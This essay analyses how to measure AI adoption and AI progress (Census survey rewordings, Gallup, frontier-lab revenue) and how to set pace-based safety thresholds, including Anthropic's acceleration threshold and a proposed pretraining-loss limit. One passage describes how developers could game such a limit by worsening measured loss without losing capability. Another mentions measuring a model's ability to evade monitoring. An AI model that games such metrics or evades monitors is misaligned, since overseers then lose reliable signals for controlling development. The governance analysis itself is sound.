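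The next table shows two such curves, in percent. In year 2, both have a level of 4 percent and a growth rate of 0.6.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final level 30% | 2.1 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 11.4 | 16.5 | 21.3 | 24.9 | 29.3 |
| Final level 90% | 2.2 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 12.6 | 21.1 | 32.8 | 46.6 | 78.8 |

On the higher curve, the yearly gain rises from 1.8 points to 13.8 by year 7, while the growth rate falls from 0.61 to 0.35. The curve's parameters never change, although the gains alone might look like a technology taking off. A rise in the growth rate would be evidence of a change, because a single logistic curve can't produce one. The growth rate of ChatGPT's user numbers rose during 2026.

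The final level, K, is almost impossible to estimate early on. The two logistic curves differ by less than 0.2 points for the first three years, which is about the sampling error of a survey with 20,000 responses. They separate clearly only in year 5, just after the lower one has passed its midpoint. The proportional growth rate falls in a straight line as the level rises and reaches zero at K, so estimating K means extending that line. Early data cover only the first few percent of the line, so a small error in its slope changes the estimate of K a lot. More responses would reduce the sampling error, but real adoption departs from a logistic curve by more than 0.2 points, which would still obscure the difference.

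If everyone could eventually adopt, logistic growth becomes a straight line when the adopted share y is plotted as *log odds*, ln(y/(1 − y)). The slope of the line is the growth rate r. A bend on this scale is a better sign that the pace has changed than a bend on a linear scale.

### The Census Bureau changes its question

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks it surveys 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample, so each business gets a questionnaire every 12 weeks. It originally asked whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the first result as 3.7 percent. By the autumn of 2025 the figure was about 10 percent.

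On November 17, 2025, the bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", which also covers uses such as marketing and accounting. The first result was 17.3 percent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), puts growth under the old wording at 68 percent in the year to September 2025, or 0.52 in logarithms. At that pace, the logarithm of adoption would have risen by only about 0.06 in the six weeks between the last old result and the first new one, but it rose by 0.55. The new wording therefore multiplied measured adoption by about 1.6.

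Analysts can handle such a break by splicing or by splitting. *Splicing* multiplies the old series by a factor that brings it up to the new level. The best way to find the factor is to ask half of a sample, chosen at random, the old question and the other half the new one, but the two published series don't overlap. The factor also varies by industry. Among the five that Allen compared, the jump ranged from 47 percent in professional services to 159 percent in manufacturing, so the factor for the whole economy changes if manufacturers later make up more of the users.

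Borrowing a conversion factor from elsewhere is worse. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the share of European firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. Based on the European relationship, 34 percent of US firms would have been using AI for any purpose in early 2025. More than six months later, half that share reported doing so in response to the new question.

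*Splitting* keeps the two parts separate, or fits them together with a jump at the known date:

ln y*ₜ* = α + β*t* + γB*ₜ* + δ · max(0, *t* − τ) + e*ₜ*

Here τ is the date of the rewording, and B is 0 before τ and 1 after it. γ absorbs the jump, so δ measures only the change in the growth rate. Splitting is safer, but δ can still mislead if adoption grows at a different pace for the uses that only the new question covers.

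The next table compares the two parts. The figures for the new wording come from the biweekly results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which also lists the rate for all US businesses.

| Measure of pace, per year | Old wording, year to September 2025 | New wording, November 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| Growth rate | 0.52 | 0.38 |
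| Change in log odds | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The pace doubled in percentage points, but mostly because the broader question starts from a higher level. The other two measures suggest a slight slowdown, if anything.

### Bends within each wording

Comparisons are more reliable when the survey wording stays the same. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two joined lines to the old series and found that the slope rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. The proportional growth rate also roughly doubled, so this wasn't ordinary logistic growth. Poleg calls the break exploratory because the program searched for the date and the errors are correlated.

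Answers to a second question, on whether the business expects to use AI within six months, give it some support. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that these expectations began to climb in August 2024, while actual use sped up at the start of 2025. The expectations have also been fairly accurate since the rewording. In November 2025, businesses' answers implied a rise of about 4 points in six months, and the actual rise by mid-May was 3.3. A question about plans may therefore give several months' warning of a change in adoption, though it has done so only once.

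The old series also produced a false alarm. In late 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by employment, had fallen by one percentage point to 11 percent, and had dropped sharply at firms with more than 250 people. Only about 440 of the 20,000 responses to each survey come from firms of that size, so a single result of 12 percent for them has a standard error of at least 1.5 points. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six surveys at a time and found that AI use at large firms under the new wording rose from around 30 percent in early 2026 to around 40 percent in October.

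The new series appears to have accelerated too. In May, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) described overall use since December as hovering between 17 and 20 percent. The 24 surveys up to early October make four complete 12-week cycles, in which use averaged 17.9, 18.9, 20.8 and 23.3 percent. The annual growth rate from one cycle to the next was 0.24, then 0.41, then 0.50. The scatter of the individual surveys suggests a standard error of about 0.07 for the 0.25 rise in the growth rate.

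The apparent acceleration would be good evidence of a real speed-up if the sample had stayed the same. But Allen notes that the bureau draws a new sample every year, and the measured rate dropped from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between late January and early February. If a change of sample caused one point of that drop, the three growth rates become 0.47, 0.39 and 0.48, and the acceleration disappears.

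A second rewording makes the series harder to follow. Because of an executive order, the bureau has asked since October 19, 2026 about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The last result before the change was 24.6 percent, and the next two were 24.2 and 25.0 percent. Those two average about 0.3 points below the earlier trend, which is within the noise.

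However, fewer respondents may be sure of their answer. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent now don't know, up from the 10 to 11 percent Allen gives for late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. If the extra three points came proportionally from users and non-users, measured use would fall by about 0.8 points even if no business stopped using AI.

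### Businesses and workers

The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead of businesses. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives Gallup's figures for August 2025, and Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* gives those for February 2026. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* contains the latest figures.

| Employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 | Growth rate over the year | Change in log odds |
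|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 50% | 53% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 28% | 32% | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Gallup's 53 percent is more than twice the Census Bureau's 25 percent, but the two don't conflict. The bureau counts a shop with three employees and a bank with 100,000 as one business each. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of businesses but employ 56 percent of workers, and they use AI the most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. It also found workers using AI at firms that had not formally adopted it. The two surveys also cover different time frames. Gallup counts an employee who used AI twice last spring, but that employee probably would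 not have used it in the bureau's two-week window.

These differences affect the trend much less if they stay constant. In log odds, business use rose by 0.48 a year and frequent use by employees by 0.45. Computer use at work spread far more slowly. Goldschlag cites a rise from 24.6 percent of employed adults in 1984 to 49.8 percent in 1997, which is 0.09 a year in log odds.

The surveys agree less about acceleration. All three of Gallup's growth rates were lower in the second half of the year than in the first, while the Census growth rate rose. Gallup rounds its figures to whole points, so the slowdown is within about two standard errors, but Gallup's data don't support the speed-up in the Census data.

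### Adding up companies' revenue

Revenue avoids the problem of wording, and Todd calls it the hardest measure to game in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Excluding Google's Gemini, the frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. Todd explains that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold and making up a rising share of the total.

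The effect is a general one. If each company's revenue grows at a constant rate g*ᵢ* and makes up a share w*ᵢ* of the total, then the total grows at the average rate G = Σ w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ*. Faster-growing companies gain share, at the rate w*ᵢ*(g*ᵢ* − G), and so

dG/dt = Σ w*ᵢ*(g*ᵢ* − G)²

The right-hand side is the variance of the growth rates, weighted by share. It's positive whenever the rates differ, so a sum of exponentials with different rates always accelerates on a logarithmic scale. The industry's frontier steepens only when a faster company overtakes the leader, but its total steepens even before that happens. G approaches the rate of the fastest company and never exceeds it.

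The formula also shows whether a changing mix of companies is enough to explain an acceleration. If OpenAI's revenue grew at a constant 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic's at 10-fold, the 4.7-fold growth in total revenue in 2025 implies that Anthropic's share rose from 18 to 39 percent that year. At the same company growth rates, total revenue would have grown at an annualized 5.5-fold in early 2026. The reported rate was 8-fold, so at least one company must have sped up. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized 81-fold in the first three months of 2026, but thought this pace unsustainable.

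In the Census data, by contrast, the mix of industries explains very little of the rise in the overall growth rate. If growth rates across industries had a standard deviation of 0.2, the mix would raise the overall rate by only 0.04 a year, but the measured rate rose by 0.25 in under six months.

Todd left open whether Anthropic would keep growing as fast after catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic has since moved ahead in revenue. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese business report, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with $50 billion in annualized revenue, about the same as two months earlier. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 50 percent between the second and third quarters.

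Anthropic now has about 63 percent of the two companies' combined revenue. If its revenue kept growing 10-fold a year while OpenAI's stayed flat, the total would grow about 6.7-fold in a year. That is slower than the annualized 8-fold of early 2026 but faster than the 4.7-fold of 2025, so a stall at OpenAI alone would not undo all of the acceleration. Two flat months are also too few to establish a new trend, especially since OpenAI's strong third quarter included the release of GPT-6 and its weak autumn followed the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

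### Adoption as the denominator

For monitoring risk, adoption data are most useful as a measure of exposure. With the terms used for incident counts, the growth of harm per unit of exposure is

g(h) = g(N) − g(r) − g(E)

so any error in the growth of exposure, g(E), passes in full to the estimated trend in harm, with the opposite sign. Suppose recorded incidents keep growing at 0.44 a year and the reporting rate is constant. The result then depends on the denominator:

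| Measure of exposure | Its growth rate | Implied growth of harm per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who ever use AI at work | 0.16 | +0.28 |
| Employees who use it at least a few times a week | 0.33 | +0.11 |
| Businesses that use AI, new wording only | 0.38 | +0.06 |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 0.41 | +0.03 |
| Employees who use AI daily | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| Businesses that use AI, ignoring the first rewording | 0.90 | −0.46 |
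| Revenue of frontier companies, as in 2025 | 1.55 | −1.11 |

The same incidents can suggest that AI use is becoming more dangerous or much safer, depending on how exposure is measured. The last two rows are plainly wrong as measures of exposure. Harm per business appears to fall by almost 40 percent in November 2025, but only because the survey question was reworded. Revenue is price times use, so it rises when customers switch to a more expensive model, even if they use it the same amount. Todd notes that Claude Mythos costs about five times as much as its predecessor.

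The best measure of adoption depends on the harm. Business surveys suit leaks of company data but leave out students and teenagers with companion apps. Counts of users miss changes in how much each person uses AI. Daily use at work grew by 60 percent in a year while the number of users grew by 18 percent, so exposure measured in conversations or tasks probably grew faster than the number of users. Harm per user would then rise even if each conversation were as safe as before.

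If adoption follows a logistic curve, the growth rate of exposure keeps falling, so the growth rate of incidents should fall with it as long as each use stays equally risky. If exposure growth dropped from 0.40 to 0.20 over two years while incidents continued to grow at 0.44, the incident chart would show a steady trend even though the growth rate of harm per use had risen from 0.04 to 0.24.

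## Rules that respond to a change of pace

A company or regulator watching an indicator has to decide what to do when a test signals a speed-up. How strongly it should respond depends on how likely the signal is to be right, and it can't work that out from the test's false alarm rate alone.

### How likely an alarm is to be right

Suppose a real speed-up has a 10 percent chance of starting in any half-year, and a test catches 60 percent of speed-ups but gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the half-years without one. On average, 1,000 half-years would include 100 speed-ups, and the test would catch 60 of them. It would also give 90 false alarms in the other 900 half-years. Only 60 of the 150 alarms would be real, so an alarm would mean a 40 percent chance of a speed-up.

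The starting probability matters as much as the test. After the same alarm, someone who thinks speed-ups start in 3 percent of half-years should put the chance that one has started at 16 percent, while someone who thinks they start in 30 percent should put it at 72 percent.

The calculation is easier in odds. A signal multiplies the odds of a speed-up by the ratio of the two signal rates, here 60/10 = 6, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 3, or 40 percent. If a second indicator is equally accurate and its errors are independent, a signal from it multiplies the odds by 6 again, raising them to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If the second indicator gives no signal, the probability drops to 23 percent.

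Two indicators help much less if they can go wrong for the same reason. In the next table, the error rates are unchanged and the indicators are assumed to catch real speed-ups independently, but some of their false alarms have a common cause.

| Share of each indicator's false alarms with a common cause | Chance of a real speed-up when both signal |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| One-tenth | 69% |
| One-quarter | 57% |
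| One-half | 43% |

If the two indicators share half their false alarms, the second raises the probability by only three points. A less accurate second indicator would do better if its errors were independent. Even if it caught only 40 percent of speed-ups, with the same false alarm rate, signals from both indicators would mean a 73 percent chance of a speed-up.

Changes in AI data often share a cause. For example, the Grok scandal led to multiple misuse reports, and the emphasis on programming tasks affects both the ECI and METR's time horizons.

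### The cost of acting and of waiting

Let C be the cost of responding to a false alarm, L the loss that a timely response to a real speed-up prevents, and *p* the probability that the alarm is real. Responding is worthwhile if

*p* · L > (1 − *p*) · C

L has to be more than 1.5 times C at 40 percent, but only more than a quarter of C at 80 percent. An alarm from one indicator can therefore justify a few weeks of extra testing without justifying a halt to training.

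Waiting for a second signal delays the response, and if the pace really has doubled, half a year of waiting allows as much progress as a full year did before. With two independent indicators of this kind, a rule that requires both to signal catches 36 percent of speed-ups and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of quiet half-years. A rule that accepts either one catches 84 percent, with false alarms in 19 percent. The looser rule suits responses that take little money or effort, while more demanding responses call for the stricter one.

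Competition raises C for a company that acts alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. By the same argument, L is lower because a lone pause prevents less harm. An agreement among developers would lower C and raise L.

### Thresholds that companies define by pace

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Models can meet it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or through a "dramatic acceleration". For the latter, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall capabilities at twice the baseline rate. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of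 the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic measures the doubling on a logarithmic scale. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the combined factor is 9, and a year at double the pace brings a factor of 81. In February 2026, Anthropic described this in the policy as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, after some readers had thought it would.

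The July text compares the current pace with two baselines, neither tied to fixed years: the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. Nobody can observe the first, and the second leaves room for choice. On Anthropic's capability index, the recent slope is about 29 points a year. The threshold is 30 points a year if the fastest earlier pace was 15, but 36 if it was 18.

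The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher multiple. One way to reach its "Critical" level for AI self-improvement is to make a generational advance, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number.

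| Company | Required multiple | Baseline | Who measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | 2 | Expected pace, and fastest sustained pace, without significant help from AI | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | 5, for several months | 2024 | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | None stated | "Historical rates" | Google DeepMind |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk reports. The company must get an outside review when a report covers models past the threshold and the public version omits important information. One outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

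Crossing Anthropic's threshold does not oblige the company to slow down. The company plans ambitious security research, complete logs of critical development work, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review. The policy also has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, including a strong argument that even attackers backed by a major state couldn't steal and misuse the models, but Anthropic doesn't commit to following these on its own.

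### Could a test confirm a doubling in time?

Suppose a company's capability index has been rising by 15 points a year, and the pace then doubles to 30. The company finishes a new model every two months, and scores scatter randomly around the trend by 3 points. An analyst knows the old slope exactly and fits a separate line to the new models, because scores may also have jumped when the pace changed.

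An analyst needs six models over ten months to have the usual four-in-five chance of detecting that the pace has changed. Distinguishing a doubling from a 50 percent increase takes nine models over 16 months, by which time the company has made as much progress as it would have made in 32 months at the old pace. Detection is harder with real data, because the old slope is uncertain and successive models often share a pretraining run.

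More data can't fully solve the problem. If the true multiple is exactly 2, the estimate will fall below 2 half the time, no matter how long the record is. A rule that requires confidence in a doubling will therefore trigger only when the true multiple is well above 2. METR judged Anthropic's multiple in October to be about 2 but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, so its judgment could not have established whether the pace had doubled.

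A rule that also counts an *expected* doubling avoids the wait, and Anthropic has used that option. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the company's stock market filings. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On November 9, it wrote in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model didn't meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day it declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

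As Zinner notes, the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. But the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. Outsiders can at least dispute a measured slope, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

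The remaining conditions also require judgment. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had become a key reason the faster trend continued. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent the acceleration from becoming self-reinforcing, though this is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

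A lower threshold that triggers a milder response would help. For instance, a signal at 1.5 times the baseline could bring forward the next risk report. Anthropic's policy mentions the possibility of a lower threshold, and the company may soon go further. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it is preparing a policy framework on the speed of AI development itself.

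### A common limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposed limiting a level instead. Developers would agree on a value of pretraining loss, together with other measurements, and commit not to go below it until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage that gives an example of a milestone that would meet this condition, a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. Once the first limit had served its purpose, developers would set another. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 50 percent.

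A loss limit doesn't require a baseline or a trend, and developers can check it before a model's later training. It also covers improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss, as a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz points out. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

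Comparing companies is harder because, as Davidmanheim notes, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the file into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,560, their losses per token are 0.69 and 0.58, and only the second appears to have passed the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this if both companies test on the same text and neither has trained on it.

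Kaplan mainly objects that pretraining loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a falling limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The scores come from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply.

Companies could also evade the limit. Kaplan argues that a developer can, with almost no downside, change its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z occurred.

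A limit on pretraining alone, though meant to buy time for safety, would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also pointed out that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. Progress would then jump when the limit moved, much as a backlog may have produced OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026.

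Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models with public weights, ECI scores at a fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast as the frontier for such models, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If that held for the leading companies, a limit would slow the ECI's rise from 15 points a year to about 8, roughly its pace before it sped up in 2024. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to them, especially if the limit leaves later training as the only way to improve. Companies would then shift their effort to later training, and the ECI would probably rise by more than 8 points a year.

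These objections apply to using loss as the only measure, which Pachocki didn't propose. Pachocki also acknowledged several of the problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and of accounting for progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues analyzed a simple version, in which companies wait at least a few months before training a model with a lower loss. They thought it would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing development. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last measures pace, and using it would bring back the problem of confirming a multiple.

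### Criteria for escalating incidents

Governments face a similar choice when they decide which AI incidents need an international response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria and compares them with the rules in force in April 2026.

| Criterion | What it checks | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AI causation | Whether AI contributed to the incident | Filter |
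| Scope | Whether existing rules exclude it, as with some military uses | Filter |
| Immediate escalation | Help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model, or loss of control over it | Single event |
| Pattern | Earlier incidents with the same root cause within a set period | Count over a period |
| Harm | Type of harm, and severity of at least 4 on a five-point scale | Severity |
| Cross-border spread | Whether containment requires several countries | Extent |
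| Irreversible harm | Permanent damage with effects in other countries | Severity |
| Near miss | Narrowly avoided harm that reveals a wider weakness | Single event |

None of the eight criteria uses growth as a trigger. The pattern criterion comes closest, but it groups incidents so that assessors can judge their combined severity, and doesn't compare one period with the previous one. Gomez and colleagues considered speed of spread as a separate criterion and decided that it affects urgency but shouldn't determine escalation.

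Of the ten incidents assessed against the criteria, five led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action. The sexualized images made with Grok qualified only because the pattern criterion combined them. Even when combined, they did not reach severity 4 in any single category on the quantified scale, and neither did a case about psychological harm from chatbots, so escalating both cases depended on the assessors' judgment.

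For harm that never stops, Gomez and colleagues argue for rules that respond to "an abnormal change in its rate, severity, or distribution". They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of serious mental health problems. A rule that responds to the presence of such harm would signal either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues say that no AI framework responds to abnormal changes yet. Banks already track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance.

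Gomez and colleagues concede that recorded AI incidents are too few for reliable baselines, but the companies' own data are plentiful enough. Random error in a count of 500,000 is about 0.14 percent, so even small changes would be detectable, though many would come from new filters or definitions. The tolerance should apply to the share of users affected, since the number affected also rises as ChatGPT gains users.

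### Where levels work better

A single event can be serious enough to require a response without evidence of a trend. International health rules, for example, require countries to report even one case of smallpox. Similarly, the first theft of a powerful AI model should trigger a response, without waiting for a second theft to calculate a growth rate. According to Gomez and colleagues, however, California's law counts the theft of a model as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

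Levels are also easier to verify, because nobody has to choose a baseline period, a scale or a date when the trend changed. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance include thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or an outage of more than 24 hours, which a bank and its regulator can both check within days.

However, a level can't show how much time remains. At the slopes that Cotra and colleagues fitted to OpenAI's losses, the company would cross Pachocki's range from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks at the 2026 pace, but in 11 months at the earlier one. If developers need six months to build better monitors, they should start when the loss is still 0.078 above the limit at the faster pace, or 0.011 above it at the slower one. The limit can stay fixed while the margin for starting work grows with the measured pace. An error in the slope would then make developers start too early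 or too late, but it wouldn't change the limit.
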